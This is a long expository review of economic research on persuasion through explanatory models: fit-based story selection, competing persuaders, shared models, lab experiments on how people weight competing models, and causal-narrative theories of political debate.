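Tailored stories depend on receivers who pick one model and ignore the rest. Suppose the election voter starts with equal confidence in the two stories and weights them by fit. After a declared win, the sloppy-count story has a weight of 0.6 and implies a belief of 50%, while the rigged-count story has a weight of 0.4 and implies a belief of zero. The average is 30%, the same as her initial belief, and it is also 30% after a declared loss. Aina proves that a receiver who averages in this way always has Bayes-consistent beliefs, because averaging over a fixed set of models amounts to using one blended model. Averaging did not protect Pat from a broker who designed his model after seeing the return. Whether people select a single model therefore matters much more for tailored stories than for persuasion after the data arrive.

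Ispano (2023), in *The perils of a coherent narrative*, replaces the fit test. His receiver knows how often each kind of news arrives but not what it means, and she accepts any model that preserves those frequencies. Suppose 30% of projects are good and the news about a project is accurate 75% of the time. Good news then arrives 40% of the time and bad news 60%. An investor invests if she thinks a project is at least 50% likely to be good, and the persuader always wants her to invest. If he speaks after the news, he doesn't need to distort what good news means, and when bad news arrives he can say that every good project produces bad news. She always invests and is right 30% of the time.

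If he has to commit to one model beforehand, her posteriors must average to her prior, and he can no longer win in both cases. He chooses to win after bad news, the more common case, by telling her in advance that every good project produces bad news. She then invests after bad news and refuses after good news, so she is right only 25% of the time. She would do better if he also designed the news, because he would then have no reason to misrepresent it. He would copy the prosecutor's investigation, and she would be right 70% of the time. Ispano accepts that a story in which good news is bad may be too strange for anyone to believe, and suggests that theories of persuasion need a better account of what people will accept.

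*Strategic communication of narratives* (Bauch and Foerster, 2025) studies a more sophisticated receiver, who knows the persuader's motives and allows for them. In one example, a politician's record is a success, a failure and another success. Each outcome reflected either ability or the toss of a coin, and only the politician knows which. The voter's prior is that the politician's ability, measured as a success rate, is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 100%. The best-fitting of the eight possible models is that both successes reflected ability and the failure was bad luck. It has a fit of 1/6 and implies an ability of 75%. If all three outcomes reflected ability, the estimate would be 60%, but the fit would be only 1/12.

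A politician who wants only a slightly inflated estimate can still tell the voter something useful. But if the politician wants an estimate more than about 21 percentage points too high, the voter learns nothing from any claim and must choose among all eight models herself. If she picks the one that fits best, her estimate is 75%, the same as the politician would have told her, so seeing through the politician doesn't help her. If she weights the eight equally, her estimate is 56%, and if she chooses the estimate that minimizes the worst-case expected error, it is 52%.

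Bauch and Foerster also compare this voter, when she resolves her doubts by fit, with a naive voter who ignores the politician's motives. The politician does better with the naive voter whichever model is true. The suspicious voter would also sometimes be better off naive, because her suspicion can block messages that would have helped them both.

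## Does competition between persuaders bring people closer to the truth?

Courts and elections let opposing sides answer each other, partly in the hope that the audience will end up nearer the truth. Schwartzstein and Sunderam find that competition often fails to achieve this when the sides offer competing interpretations instead of facts. In their theory, several persuaders see the same data and each proposes a model. The receiver adopts whichever model fits the data best, including her own default.

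### Two brokers

Suppose a second broker, who sells index funds, also talks to Pat about the managed fund that had a high return last year. Pat will consider any model, and now invests more in the fund the more likely it seems to be good. The first broker therefore gains when Pat becomes more confident that the fund is good, and the second gains when Pat becomes less confident.

On his own, the first broker could raise Pat's belief that the fund is good to 57% with a story whose fit is 35%. The second broker can easily offer a story that fits better, such as that good funds always have a high year and bad funds have one half the time. That story has a fit of 60% and brings Pat down to 33%. He can then go further and say that high returns were bound to happen whether the fund was good or bad. This has a fit of 100%, so Pat adopts it and returns to the prior of 20%, compared with the 43% Pat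 would have believed without either broker.

The second broker cannot push Pat's belief below 20%. A story that lowered it to 10% would have a fit of at most 89%, and the first broker could defeat that story by saying himself that high returns were bound to happen. After a low year, Pat's default would give 8%, and the same contest would raise it to 20%, so last year's return no longer affects Pat's belief.

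Schwartzstein and Sunderam's general condition uses the best fit of any model that leads to a belief q, which is 1/movement. Call it Fit(q). The belief q can survive in equilibrium if and only if:

Fit(q) ≥ fit of the default

Fit(q′) ≤ Fit(q), for every belief q′ that some persuader prefers to q

The second line means that no persuader can use a better explanation to win the receiver over to a belief the persuader prefers. This favours persuaders whose conclusions are close to what the receiver already thought, because the receiver doesn't have to change his mind as much to accept them.

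When two or more persuaders compete, there is always an equilibrium in which the audience keeps its prior belief. If one persuader says the data were inevitable, that explanation has a fit of 1 and leaves the prior unchanged, so another persuader gains nothing by offering a different one. In principle, this could happen even with two brokers who both want to sell Pat the managed fund. For them, any belief from the prior of 20% up to 57% is an equilibrium, though Schwartzstein and Sunderam allow that the one at the prior may not be the most natural.

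The true belief is not guaranteed to survive in the same way. Suppose Pat's default is correct and two honest advisers both want Pat to believe 43%. That belief survives, with a best fit of 47%. But if the index-fund broker joins them, he can offer the story that leads to 33%, which has a fit of 60%, and 43% no longer survives. Adding more honest advisers does not change this.

### When competition neutralises the data

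If one persuader gains from every rise in a fully open receiver's estimate and the other gains from every fall, their competition always returns her to her prior. Schwartzstein and Sunderam suggest that this may explain why opinions on subjects such as climate change hardly move as evidence accumulates, even though field studies have found that a short conversation can change people's minds. A canvasser at the door has no opponent present, while the public debate has persuaders on every side.

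The result is weaker if the brokers care only about whether Pat reaches the 50% needed to invest. The second broker then has no reason to lower a belief of 49%, and Pat can end up with any belief under 50%. Pat stays out of the fund but may still learn something from its return.

The effect of competition also depends on whether the receiver is willing to believe that the data were inevitable. The investor in the five startups would go back to 50% if she were open to every model. If she considers only breaks in the record, she stays at 80%, because the opponent of the investment cannot offer a model she will accept that fits better than a break after the second failure. Schwartzstein and Sunderam give another example with a limited set of models, in which competition moves beliefs only part of the way back to the prior.

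Some data also leave no room for argument. If a company's earnings are plainly bad but its recent share prices, properly understood, are good news, competing analysts may lead investors to disregard the prices and react too strongly to the earnings.

### Honest advisers with false stories

An honest adviser who wants to keep Pat at 43% could repeat the true model, but the first broker would still take Pat to 57%. The adviser does better by claiming that good funds always have a high year and bad funds have one a third of the time. These are the true figures, 75% and 25%, each multiplied by 4/3. Their ratio is unchanged, so Pat still ends at 43%, but the fit rises to 47%. No story that brings Pat to 50% can have a fit above 40%, so the broker loses the sale.

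In the startup example, the best-fitting model that leads to the correct belief fits 29 times as well as the true model. The persuader can raise the investor's estimate to only 76% against an adviser who uses this model, compared with 99% against an adviser who uses the true one. Schwartzstein and Sunderam conclude that people who insist on accurate explanations are at a disadvantage when they argue. For example, a climate scientist who feels obliged to say that some of the variation in temperature is probably noise gives an advantage to someone who claims to explain all of it.

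The tactic can mislead the receiver when they use the story again. If Pat applied the adviser's model to a fund that had a low year, Pat would be certain that the fund was bad, although the correct probability that it is good is 8%. The tactic also fails against the index-fund broker, whose story has a fit of 100%.

### Why competition in information works better

Competition usually does more to reveal the truth in theories where persuaders produce evidence. In *Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games* (2020), several senders choose what the receiver will learn, and one side's gain is the other's loss. Full disclosure is always an equilibrium, and typically every equilibrium reveals the truth. If the receiver has a limited number of actions to choose from, she generally learns enough to take the right one.

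Any sender can reveal the truth alone, and the others cannot hide it again. If keeping Pat uncertain helped the first broker, it would hurt the second, who would then publish the evidence himself. *Collective Sampling* (Zhou, 2023) reaches a similar conclusion about senders who keep gathering evidence in public until all of them agree to stop. Adding senders, or making their interests differ more, leads to more information. But *Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games* cites earlier work in which competition reduces disclosure.

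These theories hold the receiver's model fixed, so a new fact has one meaning and an opponent can answer it only with more facts. When persuaders supply the model, an opponent can accept a true fact and offer a model in which it is uninformative.

### One message for two people

A persuader's own stories can also compete with each other. Schwartzstein and Sunderam introduce a second investor, Oscar, who starts with a 40% belief that the fund is good. His default model is that good and bad funds each have a 64% chance of a high year, so last year's return doesn't change his belief. Like Pat, he invests only if he is at least 50% confident that the fund is good.

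The broker can persuade both Oscar and Pat by talking to each in private. Oscar's default fits better than Pat's, so he needs a story that makes high years fairly common, such as one in which good funds always have them and bad funds have them 40% of the time. That story has a fit of 64% for Oscar and brings his belief that the fund is good to 62.5%. Pat needs a story in which bad funds have high years no more than 25% of the time. Oscar would reject such a story because its fit for him is at most 55%.

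If the broker has to put his case in a newsletter, he cannot persuade both Pat and Oscar to invest. Pat finds the story meant for Oscar convincing, with a fit of 52%, but it lowers Pat's belief to 38%. Printing both stories doesn't help, because Pat would choose Oscar's as the better fit. The broker can even lose a customer this way. If Pat's prior were 25%, Pat would reach 50% and invest without any persuasion, but Oscar's story would lower Pat's belief to 45%.

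If two investors can each be persuaded alone, a single public story can persuade them both as long as they share either the same prior or the same default.

### People who exchange explanations

Explanations can compete even when no one gains from persuading others. The voters who settled on the rigged-election model were only talking to each other. The example comes from a 2022 paper that Schwartzstein and Sunderam (2024) later retitled *Sharing models to interpret data* and revised in December 2025.

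In the 2022 version of their paper, Schwartzstein and Sunderam describe how people who share models in conversation become more convinced that they can explain what happened, and usually react less to it. If everyone is open to every model and hears everyone else's, they all return to their prior beliefs, each with an explanation that fits what happened perfectly.

Suppose voters think the left and the right are equally likely to govern better, and then something happens that, properly understood, settles the question. Their first reactions vary widely. Those who now give the right at least a 75% chance talk only among themselves, as do those who give the left at least 75%. Someone who first jumped to 90% for the right will drift back to 75%, the belief in her group closest to the prior, because the model behind it has the best fit in the group, at two thirds. The two groups end up less extreme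 than many of their members were at first, but they still disagree. Putting everyone in one conversation would end the disagreement by bringing them all back to 50%, so they would have learned nothing from the event.

The groups do not have to be isolated from each other, since an outside argument still has to beat the best explanation already circulating in the group. Schwartzstein and Sunderam apply this to vaccine sceptics, who often know some of the arguments for vaccines but have heard a much wider range of arguments against them. A single opposing argument has a better chance of persuading a group that has not yet found its best explanation.

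Disagreement can also spread to related questions. In another of their examples, voters think the left governs better in crises that call for scientific expertise, and they initially put the chance of such a crisis at 50%. After groups form around political reactions to an event, the left-leaning group raises that estimate to 62.5% and the right-leaning group lowers it to 37.5%.

Their evidence is suggestive. They cite research on Twitter users opposed to gun control, who became more open to it after mass shootings and drifted back over the following weeks. They argue that motivated reasoning would have led those users to explain the shootings away at once. But a fading emotional response would produce the same pattern.

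Ederer (2024), in *Discussion of "Sharing Models to Interpret Data"*, objects that sharing seems only to make matters worse in this theory, since the more models people hear, the less they learn. He also finds it unrealistic that each person hears and evaluates thousands of interpretations. When people have fewer models to choose from, talking can strengthen their reactions. In one of Schwartzstein and Sunderam's own examples, optimistic venture capitalists first credit startups' success to high profits. They then switch to a better-fitting model based on the managers' experience and become more optimistic.

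Sharing can also help people who misread what they see. Rodríguez Farrés and Cerquides (2026), in *Contagious Misinterpretations*, study people who exchange both conclusions and interpretations, and who blend the interpretations they hear instead of choosing the one that fits best. Suppose 80% of a population has had an effective vaccine, and vaccinated people make up only half of the severe hospital cases. Some people expect an effective vaccine to cut that share to 5% and a useless one to leave it at 80%. Half is closer to 80% than to 5%, so they conclude that the vaccine is useless. The rest correctly expect an effective vaccine to cut the share to half.

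With these numbers, the formulas of Rodríguez Farrés and Cerquides imply that the demanding members will mislead everyone once they hold about 27% of the influence if people share only conclusions, or about 47% if people share interpretations too. Sharing interpretations therefore protects the group from being misled when the demanding members' influence lies between those figures. It does harm if they have little influence over conclusions but dominate the discussion of what an effective vaccine would look like. In this theory nobody checks interpretations against the data, so a group that adopts a bad one keeps it.

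### The most confident modeller

People with different models may also differ in how much they trust them, which matters when the most confident person bids highest or speaks first. *Competing Models* (Montiel Olea, Ortoleva and colleagues, 2022) considers people who see the same data but use different variables to make a prediction. The person who expects the smallest squared error tends to have a simple model when there is little data, and generally has a complex one when there is a lot.

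Ordinary regression gives a rough idea of why. A modeller's expected squared error is about the variance her variables leave unexplained, multiplied by 1 + k/n, where k is the number of coefficients she estimates and n is the number of observations. Suppose one analyst uses a single variable and leaves a variance of 1.1 unexplained, while another uses five and leaves 1.0. With 20 observations, the first expects an error of 1.16 and the second 1.25, so the first is more confident. With 200 observations, the errors are 1.11 and 1.03, so the second is more confident.

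Montiel Olea and colleagues use this result to argue that entrepreneurs and investors with simple models will be overrepresented in new industries, where there is little data. In large samples, the most confident modeller never leaves out a relevant variable but may include irrelevant ones, since an extra coefficient adds almost nothing to the expected error. They suggest that this helps explain why financial economists have proposed so many "factors" to account for differences in share returns.

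## In experiments, do people adopt the model that fits best, and can advisers exploit this?

Schwartzstein and Sunderam assume that people who hear several explanations adopt the one that fits the data best and ignore the rest. Most later theories of model persuasion keep that assumption. *Weighting Competing Models* (Aina and Schneider, 2026) tested it on 300 American adults, who made guesses online about coloured balls. The experiment had no persuader, so distrust of one could not affect the answers.

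### Two robots and two bags

In each task, a computer fills two bags, A and B, with six balls each, some purple and some orange. Two "robots" each propose how many purple balls to put in each bag, and the computer follows one of the proposals, chosen at random. It then picks a bag at random and draws a ball from it. The participant sees both proposals and the colour of the ball, but not which proposal or bag the computer picked. She then gives the probability that it picked bag A. The bag is the state, the ball is the data and each proposal is a model.

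One task used these proposals:

| | Purple balls in bag A | Purple balls in bag B |
|---|---|---|
| Robot 1 | 1 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| Robot 2 | 5 of 6 | 1 of 6 |

If the ball is purple, Robot 1's proposal implies a 25% chance that it came from bag A, because one of the proposal's four purple balls is in that bag. Robot 2's proposal implies 83%, because five of its six purple balls are in bag A. Robot 2's proposal fits better, since half of its balls are purple, compared with a third of Robot 1's. A participant can find the Bayesian answer by pooling the proposals. Together they contain ten purple balls, six of them in bag A, so the answer is 60%.

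Participants did not have to calculate the 25% or the 83%. Each robot announced its prediction, and a coloured pin marked it on the slider that participants used to answer. Aina and Schneider supplied the predictions because they wanted to test only how people combine two of them, and people often miscalculate a prediction even from a single model. A broker who gives Pat a theory about funds usually supplies the forecast too.

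After some practice with one robot, each participant did seven tasks with two robots. The tasks used five different pairs of proposals, two of them twice. In four of the five pairs, the robots drew opposite conclusions from the same ball. Accurate answers raised a participant's chance of winning a $2 bonus.

### How people combined the predictions

Together, four rules predict more than 70% of the answers to within two percentage points. The table shows what each rule implies for the pair above and how often participants followed it across all seven tasks.

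| Rule | Answer after a purple ball | Answer after an orange ball | Share of all answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the better-fitting robot | 83% | 63% | 33% |
| Weight the robots equally | 54% | 40% | 18% |
| Follow the worse-fitting robot | 25% | 17% | 12% |
| Weight the robots by fit (Bayesian) | 60% | 43% | 8% |

The most common rule was to follow the better-fitting robot, as the theory predicts, but two thirds of the answers did not match it. The average answer was only about five percentage points from the Bayesian one, but this overstates participants' accuracy, because few individual answers were near the Bayesian value. Most clustered at one robot's prediction or the other's, or halfway between.

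A participant who always follows the better fit switches robots when the colour changes. In the example, she moves from 50% to 83% after a purple ball and to 63% after an orange one, so she becomes more confident in bag A whatever she sees. Tailored stories exploit this kind of Bayes-inconsistency. When a pair of proposals came up twice with balls of different colours, Aina and Schneider could compare the two answers. In half of the 300 such comparisons, both answers were on the same side of 50%. This half was made up of the 41% of all comparisons in which the answers had moved in the direction the best-fit rule predicts and the 9% in which they had moved the other way.

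These habits were fairly stable. About 40% of participants used a single rule in all seven tasks, and most of them always followed one robot and ignored the other. Carelessness does not explain why so many answers followed the better-fitting robot, because the share of such answers rose to 48% among participants who gave almost the same answer when an identical task came up again.

### Mistakes and other ways of choosing

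Aina and Schneider attribute people's choice of the worse-fitting robot mostly to mistakes in judging fit. Among participants who saw the same task with the same ball twice and followed a single robot each time, 16% switched robots, which implies a mistake in about 9% of answers. These mistakes are large, since a participant who misjudges the fit after a purple ball answers 25% instead of 83%.

But mistakes at that rate explain only some of the choices of the worse-fitting model. Of the answers that followed a single robot, 27% followed the worse-fitting one, three times as many as a 9% error rate would produce. Some people may misjudge the same task in the same way twice, and this test would miss those mistakes. Others may not be choosing by fit. Aina and Schneider estimate that 73% of the people who consistently select one model are looking for the best fit, and that 21% choose by how informative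 a model is or have a fixed favourite. The remaining 6% seem to aim for the worse fit.

Aina and Schneider found that people tended to follow the robot whose proposal fit better, and that informativeness made no measurable difference once they allowed for fit. Across all the tasks, people who followed one robot were 45 percentage points more likely to choose a given robot when it fit better. In one test, the first robot proposes that each bag holds one purple ball and the rest are orange, so the colour of a drawn ball doesn't help identify its bag. The second proposes that bag A holds only orange balls and bag B only purple ones, so the colour identifies the bag. After an orange ball, the first proposal fits better, since ten of its twelve balls are orange, but anyone who wants certainty should still choose the second. Participants showed no general preference for the second proposal.

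A person with a fixed favourite would follow the same robot whatever the colour of the ball. People did this in 11% of the paired answers and followed the better fit both times in 23%. Neither robot was much more popular than the other, though different people could still have had different favourites. The setting gave participants little reason to be loyal, since the robots were interchangeable and participants had no stake in which was right. Voters who hear one story from their own party and another from its opponents might well be more loyal.

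### People for whom fit doesn't matter

The 18% of answers that weight the robots equally are a different problem for the theory. These participants used the ball to learn about the bags but not about the robots, so they gave a model that explained the data badly as much weight as they had before seeing the data.

The fit test does not protect someone who gives weight to both models. Under the fit test, Pat rejects the broker's claim that a high year proves a fund is good. If Pat instead gave equal weight to that claim and the default model, Pat's belief that the fund is good would be halfway between 100% and 43%, or 71%. Participants had been told that the robots were equally likely to be right, but Pat would have to believe this about the broker and the default model.

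The median Bayesian answer took more than three times as long as the median answer from people who selected a single model. Aina and Schneider also gave participants a three-question test of whether they check their first intuition. Among those who used one rule consistently, each extra correct answer on the test was associated with a chance of selecting a single model that was 13 percentage points lower.

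### Changing the task

Aina and Schneider ran two more studies with almost 1,200 new participants to see whether the result depended on details of the design. In one treatment, they no longer told participants that the robots were equally likely to be right. People followed the better-fitting robot in 44% of answers, the same as in a repeat of the original design. In another treatment, participants had to click a button five times to see each prediction. They revealed both predictions in 84% of tasks, and again followed the better-fitting robot in about 44% of answers.

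In a third treatment, the robots agreed on which direction beliefs should move and disagreed only about how far. Participants followed the best-fit rule about as often as before, but in this treatment the rule does not imply Bayes-inconsistent beliefs. Such beliefs made up 9% of paired answers, compared with 55% when the robots conflicted. If random answers had caused the inconsistency in the original tasks, it should have been common here too.

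The most demanding treatment added a third robot. In one task, it proposed the average of the other two robots' proposals, so its prediction was the Bayesian answer and participants only had to copy it. For the pair in the example, it would put three purple balls in bag A and two in bag B, which gives the correct 60% after a purple ball. Across the tasks with three robots, only about 10% of answers exactly matched the middle robot's prediction, while 28% matched the best-fitting robot's. Adding the third robot reduced the share that matched the best fit from 42%, but following the best-fitting robot was still the most common rule.

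An average of two models can never fit better than both of them. Under the middle robot's proposal, a purple ball is 42% likely, between Robot 1's 33% and Robot 2's 50%. Listeners who choose by fit will therefore prefer an adviser who insists on the better-fitting of two explanations to one who honestly reports that either may be right.

The pins on the slider may have made it too easy to follow one robot. Copying a pin takes no thought, and neither does aiming for the midpoint between two pins, which was the second most common answer. The third robot's answer was also easy to copy but was not popular. However, no treatment made participants work out the predictions themselves. Participants also compared fits by counting a dozen balls, whereas the fit of a theory about vaccines or share prices is much harder to judge.

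People may be more likely to act on a single model when the models are complex. In *Model Uncertainty*, Musolff and Zimmermann (2025) asked participants to estimate a company's value when either of two models might be right. When the models were complex, participants completely ignored this uncertainty in their actions, although their stated beliefs still reflected it. Aina and Schneider measured only beliefs, so they may have understated how often someone like Pat would act on a single story.

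### An adviser with three numbers to choose

Barron and Fries put a persuader, the adviser, back into the experiment. The adviser and an investor see the same ten-year record of a fictional company, which shows only whether each year was a success or a failure. Both know that the company changed its chief executive once, and that each chief executive had a constant chance of success. The investor estimates the current chief executive's success rate and earns more the closer she gets. Before she gives her estimate, the adviser sends her a story made up of three numbers: the year of the change, the old chief executive's success rate and the new one's.

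Some advisers earn more the higher the investor's estimate is, some earn more the lower it is, and the rest earn more if it is accurate. In the basic version, the investor doesn't know which kind of adviser she has. In one treatment the adviser knows the true process behind the record, and in another he knows no more than she does.

Barron and Fries measured a story's fit by the probability it gives to the whole ten-year record. They did not need to average over a prior, because each story gives exact success rates. One record they use as an example runs as follows: failure, success, success, failure, four successes, failure, success. Multiplying the probabilities of the ten results gives the fits of some possible stories:

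| Story | Last year of old chief executive | Old success rate | New success rate | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-fitting | 4 | 50% | 83% | 0.42% |
| Optimistic | 4 | 50% | 95% | 0.24% |
| Pessimistic | 4 | 50% | 30% | 0.01% |
| Pessimistic, with a later change | 8 | 75% | 30% | 0.23% |

All the fits are small because any particular ten-year record is unlikely, so only their relative sizes matter. An adviser who wants the investor to be pessimistic can't make a convincing case if the new chief executive arrived after year 4, since five of the next six years were successes. If he says instead that the change came at the end of year 8, he can credit the old chief executive with the good years. He still claims a 30% chance of success under the new one, but his story now fits 22 times as well.

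Advisers in the experiment behaved much like this. They exaggerated the new success rate in the direction that paid them, and they changed the rest of the story to make the exaggeration fit. On average, both those who wanted high estimates and those who wanted low ones kept their claims close enough to the record to remain believable.

### How far investors moved

Investors who met an adviser paid for high estimates became more optimistic than those who met one paid for low estimates. Both groups ended up further from the truth than investors whose advisers gained from accuracy. These results held even when the adviser knew nothing that the investor didn't.

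The average effect was modest. When planning further treatments, Barron and Fries (2025), in *Narrative Persuasion 3*, put persuasion by equally informed advisers at 4.8 percentage points. Investors could see the record themselves, and its ten results were easy to take in.

Investors' estimates were closer to the adviser's claim when his story fit better. This alone is weak evidence that fit persuades people, because a moderate claim usually fits better and is also nearer to what the investor already thought. Barron and Fries therefore varied the stories' fit themselves and found that investors were more likely to believe a story when its fit improved. They also compared claims about the new chief executive made with and without an explanation of the past, and found that a good explanation made a claim more persuasive than a bad one did.

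This is difficult to reconcile with the standard theory of strategic communication, in which an investor who can work out an adviser's incentives learns nothing from him if he has no extra facts. If he does know more, she responds only to his claim about the current success rate, because a dishonest adviser can adjust the rest of his story as he likes. Investors in the experiment did respond to the rest of the story. But listening to an equally informed adviser wasn't necessarily foolish, because an investor unsure of her own reading of the record might reasonably hope that he was one of the advisers paid for her accuracy.

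### Competing with another story

In another treatment, the adviser saw a rival story before writing his own, and the investor had to say which of the two was closer to the truth. In the first round, the rival story correctly described the process that had generated the record. Investors chose the adviser's story 49% of the time.

Investors chose the true story about as often as they would have by tossing a coin, probably because an adviser who has seen the results can usually find a story that fits them at least as well as the truth does. But investors were not choosing at random. When Barron and Fries varied the fit of the rival story in later rounds, investors were less likely to believe a story when its fit got worse.

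Advisers responded to competition as Schwartzstein and Sunderam predict. When the rival story fit better, advisers made their own stories fit better and exaggerated less. A strong competitor therefore protected investors to some extent, even though showing investors the truth did not guarantee that they would choose it.

Investors sometimes preferred a story that fit the data slightly worse, and Barron and Fries find that advisers seemed to allow for this when writing their stories. The theory's sharp limit is therefore better understood as a tendency.

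The experiment also provides little evidence about the theory's most extreme results, which require a fully open receiver. Advisers could choose only three numbers, within a structure that everyone knew to be correct. A real adviser can invent a new kind of cause, and he can also use tone, reputation and friendship. This might make him more persuasive, or it might make the fit of his story matter less.

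Newer experiments relax some of the other restrictions. Tony Fan and Fries tracked people's beliefs as new data arrived. Participants who saw a popular, well-fitting story held more extreme beliefs than those who saw none, overreacted to recent data and changed their minds more sharply. In ongoing work, Barron and Fries let some people choose a stake in a company's success or failure before an adviser offers a different story. People doubt stories that contradict their choice, but become more willing to revise their beliefs when such a story fits the data very well.

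### Attempts to protect investors

Barron and Fries tried three ways of protecting investors from false stories. None of them brought the average investor closer to the truth:

- **Disclosure:** Investors learned what their adviser stood to gain. An investor who knows that her adviser wants a high estimate can discount his claim, but she still has to decide how much to discount it and what to believe instead.
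- **A nudge:** A prompt intended to help investors resist a misleading story did not improve the average estimate either.
- **Private information:** Investors received information of their own. This failure is harder to explain, because an adviser cannot fit his story to facts he hasn't seen.

People may find it hard to discount a story even when they have good reason to reject it. In online experiments reported in *Learning From False Stories* (Musolff, Roth and Zimmermann, 2026), false numbers had little or no effect on people's beliefs, while false stories had a substantial lasting effect.

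Barron and Fries registered a further test in February 2025, using advisers who know no more than their investors. One group of investors sees the adviser's incentives in every round. Another group reads a much blunter warning that advisers with a conflict of interest may bias their messages, and the decision screen repeats whether this adviser has such a conflict and that he has no additional information. A third group gives an estimate before hearing from the adviser, to measure how much each person's estimate changes afterward. The registry lists no results from these treatments.

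Even complete results may not settle whether warnings help. The plan is for 90 investors in each group, about the same size as most of the earlier treatments. That gives an 80% chance of detecting a protection that cuts persuasion by 2.7 percentage points, which is more than half of the initial 4.8 points. A warning that reduced persuasion by a third would be worth having, but a test of this size could easily miss it.

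## How can opposing political stories both draw on true correlations and both survive?

The advisers in Barron and Fries's experiment persuaded investors with stories that fit a company's record. Eliaz and Spiegler (2020), in *A Model of Competing Narratives*, propose that people instead back the political story that gives them the most hope. Two contradictory stories can therefore draw on the same true statistics and both keep a following.

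### From a causal graph to a belief

A narrative in this theory is a causal graph that leads from a policy to an outcome the public cares about, usually by way of some other variable. Eliaz and Spiegler (2018), in an early draft of *A Model of Competing Narratives*, give an example from American trade policy:

trade policy → imports from China → manufacturing employment

Suppose imports are lower when the government restricts trade, and manufacturing employment is higher when imports are lower. Anyone who reads these correlations as a causal chain will conclude that restricting trade creates jobs. But the second correlation may exist only because new technology moves production abroad, which raises imports and reduces manufacturing employment at the same time. In that case, trade policy may have no effect on employment.

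The general rule for turning a graph into a belief is to multiply together the probability of each variable given its direct causes. For the trade story, this gives:

P(policy, imports, employment) = P(policy) × P(imports | policy) × P(employment | imports)

Every number on the right-hand side is accurate. The mistake comes from a missing arrow, because the formula lets policy affect employment only through imports. Someone who drew a single arrow from policy to employment would instead compare employment under each policy, which gives the right answer in Eliaz and Spiegler's theory.

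*Can Agents with Causal Misperceptions be Systematically Fooled?* (Spiegler, 2020) applies the same rule to people who make forecasts. Spiegler argues that nobody can take in the joint probabilities of many variables at once, so people learn a few correlations and join them up with a causal model. This may explain why they don't just make the comparison. In a political debate, the person telling the story also chooses which correlations to mention.

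### Hawks, doves and a hostile regime

The draft's main example is a debate about a hostile foreign regime that everyone would like to see fall. The government can be hawkish or dovish towards it. In fact policy makes no difference, and the regime falls half the time whatever the government does. The only other variable is nationalism among the rival country's people, which is strong when the government is hawkish and the regime survives, and weak otherwise. A record of 1,000 past cases might look like this:

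| Policy | Regime | Nationalism | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawkish | Falls | Weak | 293 |
| Hawkish | Survives | Strong | 293 |
| Dovish | Falls | Weak | 207 |
| Dovish | Survives | Weak | 207 |

Doves tell a story in which hawkish policy stirs up nationalism, and nationalism keeps the regime in power. Eliaz and Spiegler call this a lever narrative, because the government uses nationalism as a lever to move the regime:

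policy → nationalism → regime

Nationalism was weak in every case with a dovish policy and in half of those with a hawkish one. The regime fell in 500 of the 707 cases with weak nationalism (71%) and in none with strong nationalism. If the public chains these correlations together, it concludes that the regime has a 71% chance of falling under a dovish policy and 35% under a hawkish one.

Hawks tell an opportunity narrative. In their story, nationalism rises and falls for reasons of its own, and a government that gets tough while it is weak can bring the regime down:

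policy → regime ← nationalism

The regime fell in all 293 cases that combined a hawkish policy with weak nationalism. Nationalism was weak in 71% of all cases, so the public concludes that a hawkish policy has a 71% chance of success. It overlooks that nationalism was weak in only half of the hawkish cases. When a dovish policy coincided with weak nationalism, the regime fell half the time, so by the same reasoning the public puts the chance of success under a dovish policy at 35%.

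That last figure also depends on an assumption about what the public expects a dovish policy to achieve against strong nationalism, because the record contains practically no such cases. Eliaz and Spiegler assume that the chance of regime change in those cases is zero. If it were 50%, the public would put the overall chance of regime change under a dovish policy at 50%.

### Choosing what to believe

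In the theory, the public chooses a story and a policy together, picking the pair that gives the most anticipatory utility, the satisfaction people get now from expecting a good outcome. A policy is the share of the time that the government acts hawkishly, and the public's ideal share is 50%, for reasons unrelated to the regime. Any other share lowers people's utility by k × (distance from the ideal)², where k measures how much they mind moving away from it. If they knew that policy made no difference to the regime, they would have no reason to depart from 50%.

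This example sets k = 1. Under the opportunity story, moving from an entirely dovish policy to an entirely hawkish one raises the chance of regime change by 0.35. The public gains by becoming more hawkish until the marginal cost, which is twice the distance from the ideal, also reaches 0.35. This happens at a distance of about 0.18, so the public backs a policy that is hawkish 68% of the time. Under the lever story, the same calculation in the other direction leads to a policy that is hawkish 32% of the time.

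With either combination, the public expects a 59% chance that the regime will fall. Subtracting the 0.03 it loses by leaving its ideal policy gives an anticipatory utility of 0.56, compared with 0.50 for people who stay at the ideal policy and accept the truth. The public actually gets 0.47, because the chance of regime change is still 50% and it still loses the 0.03.

In equilibrium, every story-policy pair that people back must give the highest anticipatory utility available, and the policies they back must, on average, produce the record from which they draw their correlations. Here the government acts hawkishly 2 − √2 of the time, or about 59%. With k = 1, this requires the opportunity story to prevail about 74% of the time and the lever story 26%. Eliaz and Spiegler prefer to think of a public that swings between the two stories over the years, though the same shares could describe a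 public divided at a single moment.

### Why neither story wins

Each story becomes less attractive as the policy it supports becomes more common. If α is the share of past cases in which policy was hawkish, a hawkish policy has a (2 − α)/2 chance of bringing the regime down under the opportunity story, and a dovish policy has a 1/(2 − α) chance under the lever story. Under each story, the opposing policy has half the chance of the policy the story supports.

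| Share of past cases that were hawkish | Chance for a hawkish policy under the opportunity story | Chance for a dovish policy under the lever story |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 90% | 56% |
| 59% | 71% | 71% |
| 90% | 55% | 91% |

When governments have mostly been dovish, nationalism has nearly always been weak, and hawks can point to many missed opportunities. After years of hawkish policy, people have often seen strong nationalism, and opportunities look scarcer.

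The lever story depends on the strength of the correlation between weak nationalism and regime change. When dovish policy is rare, most cases of weak nationalism are hawkish cases in which the regime fell, so weakening nationalism looks like an almost certain way to bring the regime down. As dovish cases accumulate, people see more regimes survive with weak nationalism.

If policy were hawkish more than 59% of the time, the lever story would be more attractive, and people would move towards it until the balance returned. They would move away from it if policy were hawkish less often.

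Ambuehl and colleagues illustrate the same logic with masks during the Covid pandemic, an example in which one of the stories is true. If nearly everyone believes that masks reduce transmission, most people wear them and there are few cases. Someone who decides that masks do nothing can then expect low case numbers without the nuisance of wearing one, so that story gains followers. Once most people have stopped wearing masks, cases are high, and the true story becomes the more hopeful one because it offers an easy way to reduce them. The true story therefore keeps some followers but cannot displace the false one.

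In the foreign-policy example, both stories survive only if people also don't mind too much about leaving their ideal policy. The draft claims that both survive for any k above about 0.35, but its formulas support this only up to a k of about 2. Above that, even a public that always believed the opportunity story would choose hawkish policy less than 59% of the time. This is too rare for the lever story to catch up, so only the opportunity story would survive.

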